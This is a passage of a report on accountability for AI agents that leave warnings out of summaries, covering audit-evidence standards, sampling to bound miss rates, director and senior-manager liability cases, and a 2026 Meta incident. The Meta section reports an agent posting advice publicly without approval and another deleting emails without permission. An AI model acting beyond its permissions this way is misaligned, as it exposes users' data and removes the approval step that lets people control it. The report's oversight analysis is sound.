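Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asks for something similar. Its *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that when auditors use an AI tool to carry out an audit procedure, the file should record the tool's version, any prompts or data they entered, how they made sure the data was complete, and how they used the output. The firm can keep the records of the tool's development and testing centrally. This seems sensible, since otherwise every team would have to document the same software again.

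The FRC also says auditors may need to document less about a language model they use for research if they check all of its output against the sources it cites. This check can catch false statements, but not an article the model failed to find.

Inspectors from the PCAOB and the FRC regularly read audit files, which gives auditors a reason to keep them properly. In most companies, nobody will look at the agent's records until something has gone wrong, unless internal audit checks them.

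### Testing a report for what it leaves out

When auditors use a report that the company's staff or systems produced, AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on evidence, requires them to test whether the information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough for their purpose.

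Auditors test accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test the accuracy of a list of unpaid bills, an auditor picks entries from the list and looks for the invoice behind each one. Checking every entry might not reveal a missing bill, so to test completeness she has to start from other records. She might take payments the company made after the end of the year, work out which were for earlier purchases, and check whether those bills were on the list.

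To test the supplier summary for completeness, someone would look up the 140 suppliers in the official insolvency register and check that the summary mentions every notice. Starting from the folders connected to the agent would be a weaker test, because a notice may be in a folder that the agent had no permission to open.

In 2024 the PCAOB amended AS 1105 and a related standard to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to examine large amounts of electronic data. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under one change, when a company gives the auditor electronic information it received from outside, such as bank data, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test either whether anyone altered the information or the controls that would prevent this, and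 so cannot rely on a file just because it carries a bank's name. By the same reasoning, an agent's summary of a credit report is less reliable than the report itself.

Another change requires auditors who set criteria to pick out unusual items to consider whether those items reveal an error, a weak control or a risk they had overlooked. It does not address the remaining items. AS 1105 already states that auditors cannot project results from specially selected items to the whole population, so an auditor who investigates every transaction that the software flagged still has no statistical evidence about those it did not flag.

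### When a manager's review counts as a control

The alternative under AS 1105 is to test the company's controls, many of which consist of a manager reading a report and approving it. In 2013 the PCAOB's staff warned in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review works. The auditor has to find out what the manager was looking for, how large a difference would make her investigate, what she did about the differences she found, and whether the report was complete.

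The rule "The procurement manager reviews the supplier summary every Monday" would not pass. The manufacturer could replace it with a rule for advance payments above £20,000. On the day of payment, the reviewer looks up the supplier in the insolvency register and checks the agent's log for files it could not open. If she finds an insolvency notice or an unopened file, the payment stops. She records what she found, and only the head of procurement can release the money.

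An auditor could test that rule by choosing 25 payments and asking for the evidence behind each one. She would especially want to see one that the reviewer had stopped. If the reviewer stopped none in a year, perhaps no supplier got into trouble, or perhaps nobody was really checking. She could plant a few false entries, as the researchers did in the experiment on AI employees, to help find out which. The managers in that experiment missed most of the errors, so their approval would be a poor control however carefully the company recorded it.

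### How many unflagged items to check

Reviewers can't recheck everything an agent leaves out, but they can use a random sample to put a limit on how often it misses something. Suppose that 5% of the documents left out of the supplier summary should have been in it. A reviewer who opens one at random has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of finding nothing wrong in 59 documents is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. That chance would be even smaller if the miss rate were higher, so after a clean sample of 59, auditors would say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

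If the miss rate is p, the chance of a clean sample of n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The agent in the supplier example leaves out 1,388 of the week's 1,400 documents.

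| Unflagged documents checked, none wrongly left out | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed warnings this would still allow among 1,388 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% | About 160 |
| 59 | 5% | About 70 |
| 299 | 1% | About 14 |

(The formula assumes a very large pile of documents. In a pile of 1,388, the limit after checking 299 is slightly lower.)

Sampling can be used to judge the agent, but it is a poor way to make any particular summary safe. A clean sample of 299 documents would not have protected the manufacturer in week two, when it lost money because of a single notice. To have a 95% chance of finding one notice among 1,388 documents, the reviewer would have to open 95% of them, or about 1,319.

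For that purpose the company can spread the checking over a quarter. A reviewer who checks 25 random documents a week, at three minutes each, will spend an hour and a quarter a week and will have checked 300 after 12 weeks. If she finds no misses, the company can say that the agent's miss rate over the quarter was probably below 1%, assuming she would recognise every miss. If she would catch only half of them, like the clinicians who checked AI-drafted notes, the limit rises to 2%.

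One miss in 59 documents raises the limit to nearly 8%. A company that wants to allow for one miss and still claim "below 5%" has to plan on 93 documents from the start. If the agent does miss one, the company should also find out why. An agent that can't read scanned letters will probably miss the next one too, whatever its average rate.

Random sampling is less likely to reveal missed warnings when warnings are rare. The miss rate here is the false omission rate from the radiology studies, which is low for any system when there is little to find. If one document in 1,000 contains a warning, a random sample of 299 would contain no missed warnings about three times in four, even if the agent missed every warning.

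In that case, it is better to test the agent on documents known to contain warnings. The company could put 59 old insolvency notices into a copy of the supplier files and run the agent on them. If the agent reports all 59, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar notices. If the lawyer in the earlier example had tested 59 clauses instead of ten, a tool that misses one in twenty would have had less than a 5% chance of finding them all. But the test covers only the kinds of warning that somebody thought to include, so the random sample is still worth doing.

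### The FRC's guidance on AI agents

On 30 March 2026 the FRC published guidance for audit firms on generative AI and agents. It called this the first such guidance from any audit regulator and said it was not responding to problems it had found in audits. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable" and that the guidance does not change this. The firm and the Responsible Individual, the person authorised to sign the audit report on the firm's behalf, remain accountable for the quality of the audit.

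The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is mostly about how to justify the confidence that a signature implies. It lists five ways in which a language model's output can be deficient, including omissions and fabricated information. It attributes some omissions to the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. Instructions can also cause omissions. A model told only to summarise a long document may shorten every part by about the same amount, including the part that matters to the audit.

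People can also miss a warning by misreading a correct output. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uses a tool that finds and summarises leases in a set of contracts. She mistakes its output for a summary of the contracts as a whole, so she never looks for other obligations that should appear in the accounts. A label stating what the tool had not looked for would have been an easy precaution.

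The FRC's guidance includes two longer examples, which differ on what a person has to read. In the first, an imaginary firm uses AI to summarise a company's board minutes. The tool numbers the sections, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the meetings and combines the results. Its instructions are to cite a section for everything it includes, and to include a matter when in doubt. Even so, the auditor must read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete. The firm considered building a more complex tool that might have made her reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

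This is the soundest check for omissions in any of the cases so far, but it uses up much of the time that a summary is supposed to save. The tool becomes a second reader that may catch something the auditor missed. An auditor who uses it this way should probably read the minutes before the summary, for the same reason that a radiologist should read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

In the other example, the tool reads a company's sales contracts and gives each one a risk score. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks each classification individually. The firm relies on the tool's performance in earlier tests and tells its auditors to watch for signs of unexpected risk in the contracts the tool did not select. Lowering the threshold would catch more risky contracts but give the auditors more to test.

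Staying alert is a weak safeguard if the auditors see only the high-scoring contracts. The FRC allows for other procedures on the same revenue, which may well catch some errors. But the imaginary firm could also have had someone read 59 randomly chosen low-scoring contracts. It would then have had evidence from that company, instead of assuming that the tool works as well there as it did in testing.

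The 2025 guidance gives a better example of alertness. An AI tool flags some accounting entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The auditors find that the values are correct, but they keep investigating. They ask whether the unflagged entries with the same description might be the odd ones, and discover that someone had described those wrongly. The transactions turn out to be genuine. The FRC invented this example too, but the method is practical because the auditors had to investigate the flags anyway and learned from them where else to look.

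### Whether the firms measured the effect

In 2024 the FRC asked Britain's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approve and monitor automated tools. None of them formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, according to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025). Where firms monitored the tools, they mainly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets.

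This is a striking gap in a profession whose job is to check other people's work. A firm that counts users can tell whether its staff have adopted a tool, but not whether they now find more or fewer errors. However, the finding covers all automated tools, most of which did ordinary data analysis, and the firms were using generative AI only for things like chatbots at the time. The firms did test tools before releasing them, and said they wanted to develop better monitoring.

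It is unclear whether the firms now measure the effect on quality, which matters more than it did in 2024. EY has since deployed AI agents across its global audit operations and says that people remain involved, according to *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026) from the ICAEW, the English accountancy institute. Directors must still approve a company's accounts, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that the FRC expects the companies that prepare them to keep effective oversight where they use AI. An auditor may therefore use an agent to examine a report that another agent helped to write. If both agents rely on similar models, they could miss the same problem.

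Auditors can also lose their independence from the work they check. In November 2026 the FRC published guidance on auditors who share their technology's findings with the companies they audit, or give those companies access to the technology. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the regulator sees a greater risk to independence when the finding did not come from work on the audit itself. A company that uses an agent has a similar problem if the analyst who wrote the agent's instructions also tests its output, because she will tend to look for the warnings she had already thought of.

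### Where agents strain the audit model

Audit supervision assumes that trained people do the work. A partner knows roughly what a second-year trainee can do, and can ask why they left something out. An agent's abilities are harder to predict, since it may summarise 200 contracts well and then omit a clause that the trainee would have noticed. The FRC's approach is for firms to approve a tool for a particular use rather than in general, after testing it on ordinary, unusual and deliberately ambiguous cases. This is a reasonable substitute for a training record, provided the firm uses the tool only for the purposes it tested.

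Escalation is harder to replace. A trainee who is unsure can go to his manager, and has a professional duty to do so if the matter is significant. In the contract example, the tool is instructed to ask a person when it is not confident. But the FRC also warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and an agent that has overlooked a notice will not flag it as uncertain. Fixed rules are safer for cases a company can foresee. For example, ordinary software could send every document containing the word "insolvency" to a person, regardless of the agent's assessment.

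Auditors also assume that a procedure they tested in March still works the same way in September. If the developer changes the model in week seven, the 12-week sample of supplier documents loses much of its value because half of the results describe a different agent. Auditors handle this by tracking versions and retesting after each change. In the FRC's 2025 review, most firms retested a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the employee in charge of the tool to notice the change. One firm also retested every tool at least once every three years, which is useful for a spreadsheet routine but far too infrequent for a language model. A manufacturer that rents its agent as an online service may not know that the agent has changed unless the contract requires the developer to disclose changes.

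The assumption about time is the least likely to hold. Audits have deadlines and tight budgets, but a partner can plan reviews around them. An agent can fill a reviewer's queue every day. The FRC suggests placing human checks at the riskiest steps and reviewing less where a tool has tested well. Reviewing less is probably unavoidable, and this approach at least makes the firm decide openly what nobody will read. Because months of good results can make reviewers careless, a company should keep planting errors after the agent has passed its first tests.

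Finally, auditors look for errors large enough to matter to someone reading the accounts as a whole, and they promise reasonable assurance, not certainty. A lost advance payment to one packaging supplier might be too small for them to pursue. The procurement manager's job is to prevent that loss, so he needs the register search before each large payment even if the agent has an excellent record.

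## Directors and senior managers who relied on incomplete reports

Company directors base decisions on reports that managers have filtered and shortened, so they depend on other people to pass on warnings. Courts and regulators in Australia, Britain and the US state of Delaware have had to decide when someone who relied on such a report should still be held responsible for the result. Most of their cases concern reports by people, one concerns ordinary screening software, and none concerns an AI agent. But a company that replaces a manager's summary with an AI agent's will face the same dispute when a warning goes missing.

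### Centro: the directors who missed the short-term debt

Centro, an Australian group that owned shopping centres, classed large debts due within a year as long-term in its 2007 accounts. Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia ruled in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011) that the seven directors who approved the accounts had broken the law by doing so, although he found them honest, intelligent and experienced.

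Investors look at short-term debt to judge whether a company can repay or refinance the debts that fall due soon. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia's later judgment on penalties, gives the sums. The main company's accounts showed about A$1.1 billion of short-term debt, when the correct figure was A$2.6 billion. A related trust's accounts showed none, when they should have shown almost A$600 million. Centro also failed to disclose that, after the financial year ended, it had guaranteed about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts.

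The directors had a strong case for relying on others. Centro had a qualified chief financial officer, and the accounting firm PwC had audited and cleared the accounts. The papers managers gave the board on the difficult accounting issues did not mention how to classify the debts. Centro's preliminary figures in August had shown no short-term debt, and staff corrected part of this error in the final version without telling the board. Middleton accepted that managers and auditors should have told the directors, and that the news should have made them ask questions.

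He also accepted that directors can generally rely on other people unless they know, or should know, of a reason not to. Whether such reliance is reasonable depends on factors such as the risk involved, the inquiries the director has made, and whether directors can properly delegate the task. Directors could ask others to prepare the figures, but they could not delegate approval of the accounts, because Australian law requires them to give their own opinion that the accounts are true and fair.

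The directors already had the missing information. Their monthly board papers covered the group's borrowings, and a note in the accounts explained in plain English that a debt is short-term unless the group has an unconditional right to delay payment for at least 12 months. A director who compared the two would have seen that something looked wrong. Middleton expected directors only to ask managers about it, not to work out the right accounting treatment themselves.

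The directors replied that there was too much to read. Their expert witness, an auditor with over 40 years' experience, said the group's annual statements ran to more than 3,000 pages and that non-executive directors rarely notice such errors. Middleton answered that a board controls how much information it receives. He thought the volume might excuse missing something in a less important document, but not in the financial statements. This standard is demanding but fair, because investors rely on the financial statements more than on any other document.

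A year earlier, a New Zealand judge had been more lenient with the directors of Feltex Carpets, who had also approved accounts that misclassified a bank debt. She thought it "utterly unrealistic" to say they should have checked the accounting standards themselves. Middleton did not disagree, but the Australian regulator was arguing that the Centro directors should have compared the accounts with what they knew, which required much less expertise.

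Centro therefore supports blaming a director who approves an agent's summary that contradicts something he already knows. The procurement manager would be in a similar position if he had the insolvency administrator's letter in his own inbox. Middleton stressed that the case was not about checking information beyond the directors' knowledge, so it gives little guidance on omissions that nobody in the boardroom could have noticed.

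The penalties were light. The regulator had asked the court to fine the two executives A$100,000 each and ban them from acting as directors for up to three years, according to Mondaq's *The Centro sentence*. Middleton fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer, who had admitted breaches, for two years. The six non-executive directors received only orders to pay costs and formal declarations that they had broken the law, according to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*. A declaration may still be a serious punishment for someone whose career depends on board appointments.

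### Whether an agent's summary can protect a director in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives more protection to directors who rely on others. Under Section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law, quoted in *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on certain kinds of information. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), a legal teaching text, explains that directors have to manage the company but can't be expected to verify every detail. The statute covers three sources of information, and one could argue that an agent's summary fits each of them.

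| What directors may rely on | How an agent's summary might qualify | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The company's records | The company keeps the summary in its files | Saving any document would then be enough to protect whoever relied on it |
| Reports presented by officers, employees or board committees | The head of risk presents the summary as her own report | She may have forwarded it unread |
| Reports by another person with expert competence, chosen with reasonable care | The company tested the agent before choosing it | An agent is not a person |

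An article on Mondaq concludes from the word "person" that directors must rely on the people who use and validate the AI, not on its output. An article in the National Law Review raises the same question about California's statute, which also lists the people on whose reports a director may rely. A board could answer that the developer is a legal person and an expert, but this argument looks weak for a report about the company's suppliers, because the developer is an expert in building agents and knows nothing about those suppliers.

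The directors' most promising argument is that they relied on an officer. If the head of risk tests the agent, compares its summary with some of the sources and presents the result under her own name, the directors are relying on her in the ordinary way. If she forwards the summary unread and they don't know, they may still have acted in good faith. They would find it much harder to claim protection if they knew that nobody at the company had checked the agent's work. A board that wants the protection should ask who checked the summary and how, and record the answer.

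This leaves a problem for directors who use AI to check on management. *AI in the Boardroom*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, suggests that AI tools could make boards less dependent on what managers tell them. One of Centro's board packs had more than 1,180 pages, two of which gave figures on the trust's debt, and an agent might well have found those pages. Yet a director who runs his own agent has no officer vouching for its summary, so he has the weakest claim to protection if it misses something. He can avoid most of this problem by using the agent to find extra questions while still reading the important documents himself.

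Section 141(e) protects only members of the board and its committees, so an employee who acts on an agent's summary, like the procurement manager, cannot use it. Section 102(b)(7) allows a Delaware company to exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a careless director of a company in Centro's position might have paid nothing in Delaware. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) notes that companies have only limited power to change directors' duties, and they cannot use this section to excuse bad faith.

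### The duty to get warnings to the board

Directors of Delaware companies can also face shareholder claims over a warning that never reached them. Under the Caremark standard, named after a 1996 case, they must "attempt to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists", as quoted by NACD, an American association of company directors. Shareholders rarely win because they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors made no real effort to set up such a system or knowingly ignored its reports.

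In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Three people had died after listeria contaminated its products. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. Its minutes recorded only good news about food safety. At that stage, the court had to assume the complaint was true. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business, which clearly included food safety for a company that makes only ice cream.

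The Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty to company officers in January 2023. McDonald's shareholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed colleagues himself. The judge ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. An officer may also have to report a sufficiently alarming sign in another department. The court dismissed the case in March because the directors had responded to the problem and the board had the right to decide whether to sue Fairhurst.

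*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on a board's failure to oversee AI by May 2026. The existing cases suggest that an honest failure would be hard to punish. A company that has an agent read every safety report and send the serious ones to the board has a reporting system, even if it works badly. An officer who never saw a warning can't have knowingly held it back. If the agent fails to pass on the listeria result, it may be that no one acted in bad faith, which is close to the gap that Matthias described.

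Accountability changes once somebody knows that the agent misses things. Suppose a plant manager tells the head of food safety that the agent left out a positive test in March. If the head of food safety neither fixes the agent nor tells anyone, and the agent leaves out another in June, she has ignored a warning about the reporting system itself. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it is often hard to see why an AI system behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring. But she doesn't need to know why the agent left out the test in March to see that positive results need another route to the board.

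### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulators try to establish who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, the regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers, and each manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the areas they are in charge of. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, the regulators ask whether the manager took "reasonable steps" to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not take such steps, because the government dropped an early plan to put the burden of proof on managers.

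The regime doesn't make a manager liable for every failure in their department, and it doesn't decide customers' compensation claims. How much checking is enough depends on the risk and on what the manager knew. The best illustration is a case in which a manager relied on a supplier's letter.

### TSB: a letter that promised readiness

In April 2018 the bank TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new IT platform. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible under the regime for the bank's IT and for its relationship with SABIS, the IT supplier that built and ran the platform. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, Sabadell.

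The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, described what he relied on in its *Final Notice* (2023). About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready, but that some tests were unfinished. It also referred to confirmations it had received or expected from its own suppliers, who had attached caveats. The PRA found that the assurances were partly statements of good intention or expectation rather than reports of completed work.

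Abarca told the board that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation, but he did not include the letter in the board's papers. SABIS had replaced the suppliers' caveats with a general assurance, which Abarca then reduced to one reassuring paragraph. An AI agent that condenses a long file can lose qualifications in much the same way. In both cases, it would help to give the board the original document along with the summary.

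Abarca also had reasons to look harder. TSB had already moved a few services to the platform, and each launch had run into problems, but he did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS afterwards. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, which may have made SABIS's assurances easier to accept. An auditor would have needed to test the letter before using it as evidence. Abarca could have asked for the results of the unfinished tests, which SABIS completed on 17 April, a few days before the move. He could also have asked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' caveats or merely collected their letters.

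The PRA fined Abarca £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) calls the action against Abarca the first enforcement against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers.

The fine seems fair. Unlike the operators in Elish's cases, Abarca had the authority to delay the move, and he had helped to postpone it once before. His mistake was vouching for a supplier based on a letter whose claims he had not checked. However, the PRA investigated only because the move went badly, which is less comfortable. A manager who accepted the same letter before a smooth launch would probably have heard nothing from the regulator, and might have concluded that such letters are good enough.

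### Starling: screening software that stayed silent

Banks must check their customers against the government's list of people under financial sanctions. Starling, an app-based bank, used software to do this automatically. In January 2023 the bank discovered that the software had compared customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or lived in Britain. Only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list met either condition, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*, and the setting had been wrong since July 2017. Between July 2022 and the end of January 2023, the software raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers.

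This was a missed warning on a large scale, and it is the closest of these cases to a faulty AI agent. The lack of alerts looked harmless because few people are under sanctions, so a bank might expect few. But someone could have tested the software in minutes by entering a random name from the list as a new customer. Because the software was using only 39 of the 3,088 names, there was a 98.7% chance that it would have failed to raise an alert, which would have exposed the fault.

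The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, criticised Starling for how it tested its screening systems and for a lack of internal information about the number of alerts and how it changed over time. Starling's senior managers therefore had no regular figures that might have led them to ask why the software was raising so few alerts. The law firm Stephenson Harwood highlights that an internal review also found a "capability gap" in the managers' understanding of sanctions rules.

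The regulator also found that Starling failed to follow a restriction it had agreed to in September 2021. The bank was not to open new accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but it opened 54,359 of them. Consultants later found that senior managers disagreed about which of them was responsible for applying the restriction. Nobody had enough authority and oversight to make sure it worked. Senior managers also communicated badly with some staff, including the engineers who had to change the bank's systems.

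So a regime that requires statements of responsibilities still left a new task without one clearly responsible manager. Companies that introduce AI agents face a similar risk. A statement that makes one person responsible for IT and another for purchasing may not show who must check that an agent is still reporting insolvency notices. RAND recommends a human owner for each AI system, but this would prevent the problem only if the other managers would all name the same person as the owner.

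The FCA fined Starling almost £29 million and did not fine any individual in that notice. Fining the bank was reasonable because responsibility was so unclear that picking one manager afterwards could have been arbitrary. But shareholders therefore paid for confusion that senior managers had allowed.

### What senior managers should know about AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need when AI could cause harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes the second request as one for guidance on how well managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

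The law firm RPC's *AI in financial services* summarises the committee's findings and notes that managers must be able to show understanding and control, which is hard when nobody can fully explain a system's output. The Starling case suggests that it is more important for a manager to know which list the software uses and what happens when someone enters a sanctioned name than to know how the software works inside. A manager in charge of an agent could likewise be expected to know which files it reads, how often it misses known warnings in tests, and who reviews its failures.

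The regulators' responses came out in April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA described its extensive work with firms and pointed to its AI Update of 2024, which explains how existing rules, including the senior managers regime, apply to AI. Knowing that the rules apply is useful, but a chief risk officer also needs to know how many of an agent's outputs someone should test. The FCA would help more by working through a few examples, including one in which the AI fails to raise an alert.

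### Whether personal accountability produces defensive paperwork

Critics of personal accountability reasonably worry that managers will spend their time collecting evidence to protect themselves. A manager who must one day show that she took reasonable steps has a motive to ask every supplier for a letter and every employee for a signature, whether or not anyone reads them. AI agents could make this worse by making the paperwork almost effortless to produce.

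The evidence on the regime's effects is limited. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, a large majority of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individual behaviour. But these firms were answering the regulator that supervises them, and better behaviour is easy to claim and hard to measure. Banks also all came under the regime at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group to show whether they now make fewer mistakes. In 2025 the government responded to complaints about the regime's burden by proposing to halve this burden.

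Managers may also overestimate their risk of being penalised. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, but Abarca's fine a year later was the first of its kind. Even a rare penalty can strongly affect people who fear for their careers, and an investigation that ends without a fine may still be long and unpleasant.

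The TSB case is a good answer to part of the objection. Abarca had a supplier's letter, confirmations from the supplier's own suppliers, and his signed statement to the board, and the PRA fined him because he relied too much on this paperwork. A manager who understands that decision has less reason to collect more letters and more reason to ask what evidence supports the ones she has. This will remain true only if regulators keep examining what managers checked. If they started to accept a complete file as proof of reasonable steps, they would reward managers for collecting paperwork without checking it, as the critics fear.

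Some records also help people carry out checks. If Starling's sanctions team had entered a listed name every Monday and written down whether the software flagged it, the bank would have discovered the fault in the first week or two. The manager responsible could have used this one-line record both to run the system and to defend herself later.

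## Meta's internal agent, and assigning review and escalation duties in advance

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed wrong technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. For about two hours, staff could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Several people could have stopped the advice from causing damage, but it is not obvious that any of them was responsible for doing so. A company can assign that responsibility before it starts using an agent, and guidance from Singapore's government and the internal audit profession covers much of how to do this.

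### What happened at Meta

One employee asked a technical question on the forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent resembled OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents that act on a user's behalf. The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), it should have shown the answer only to the engineer. An employee acted on the advice, and the data became visible to people who should not have had access.

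Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The Verge says the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the incident to 18 March, but The Verge wrote that it happened "last week", so 18 March may be the date of the news reports.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that nobody had mishandled user data. Clayton also argued that the agent had not changed any systems itself and had only given bad advice, as a human could have done. By Clayton's account, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

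This is partly right. People post wrong answers on work forums all the time, and nobody calls that a failure of AI. But as The Verge points out, a human might have tested the advice before sharing it. Posting the answer was also an action in itself, and the agent took it without permission. (In the previous month, an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without her permission, so the company had some warning that agents do this.)

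### Where a check was missing

| Point | What happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to post | The agent published its answer without asking the engineer | Software that blocks a post until the engineer approves it |
| Labelling | A footer identified the author as a bot | A line at the top saying that nobody had checked the answer |
| Checking before acting | An employee followed the advice without enough checks | A trial on a test system, or a question to the team in charge of the data |
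| Access limits | Acting on the advice exposed restricted data | A second person's approval for any change to who can see user data |

The agent posted its answer on its own, so the engineer who ran it had little chance to approve or reject the answer. Whoever gave the agent permission to post on the forum is the better person to question, since the agent only needed to read the forum to analyse the question.

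Meta labeled the answer. Clayton said the employee knew that a bot had written it, citing the footer and the employee's own reply in the discussion. But a reader who knows that a bot wrote an answer may still assume that the colleague who ran the bot has read it, and in this case it is possible that nobody had.

The person who followed the advice deserves some blame if they had an easy way to test it, and much less if the advice looked routine and they had no test system. Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells AI safety software, told ITPro that the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, because it "just needed a human to trust its output". Limits on the human's access are therefore especially important. Requiring a second approval for changes to data permissions would protect user data from bad advice, whether it came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. Meta's argument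 that a human could have made the same mistake is a good reason to examine those permissions, which were Meta's responsibility, as well as the employee's actions.

### Reviewing an incident without blame

Many technology companies investigate failures through a blameless incident review, or postmortem. Everyone involved writes down what they saw, what they did and why it seemed sensible at the time, and the company promises not to punish them for an honest account. John Allspaw, then an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that would explain a failure. The company then doesn't learn how the failure happened, and somebody else repeats it.

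In a blameless review of the Meta incident, reviewers would start from "the engineer should have done other checks" and ask why the advice looked safe, what checks the engineer could have made in a few minutes, and why nothing stopped the change from exposing the data. Clayton did not address these questions in comments to the press, although Meta's own security review may have.

Blameless review is compatible with accountability if the company decides in advance which conduct it will punish. American aviation has worked this way for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The psychologist James Reason suggested also asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation.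 If so, punishing the individual will probably not prevent the next failure.

A company could set similar limits for its agents. It would not discipline an employee who followed plausible advice and promptly reported the result, but it would discipline one who switched off an approval step, hid a mistake or ignored a repeated warning. The manager in charge of the agent would still have to explain the failure to senior management, who would judge her on whether the repairs were finished by the agreed date. Without this duty, everyone in a review can agree that "the system" failed without anyone fixing it.

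The promise not to punish honest accounts matters most when only one or two people know how somebody used an AI tool. At West Midlands Police, some people knew that Copilot had invented the football match while the chief constable was telling MPs that the force did not use AI. Fear of punishment may or may not explain their silence, but the force could easily have given them a safe way to speak up.

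The exposure at Meta came to light within hours, but a missed warning may never become an incident that prompts a review. A company should therefore hold the same kind of review when a test or random check finds that its agent left out a warning, even if nobody lost any money.

### What Singapore asks of organisations

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched guidelines for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The government statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls the framework the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses that use agents. Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

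In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, test and monitor it, and prepare the people who use it.

A company can limit the risks by choosing suitable tasks for an agent and giving it only the tools and data it needs for them. Each agent should have its own identity in the company's systems, and the company may need to tie that identity to a person or department. Employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the company should record the authority it delegates.

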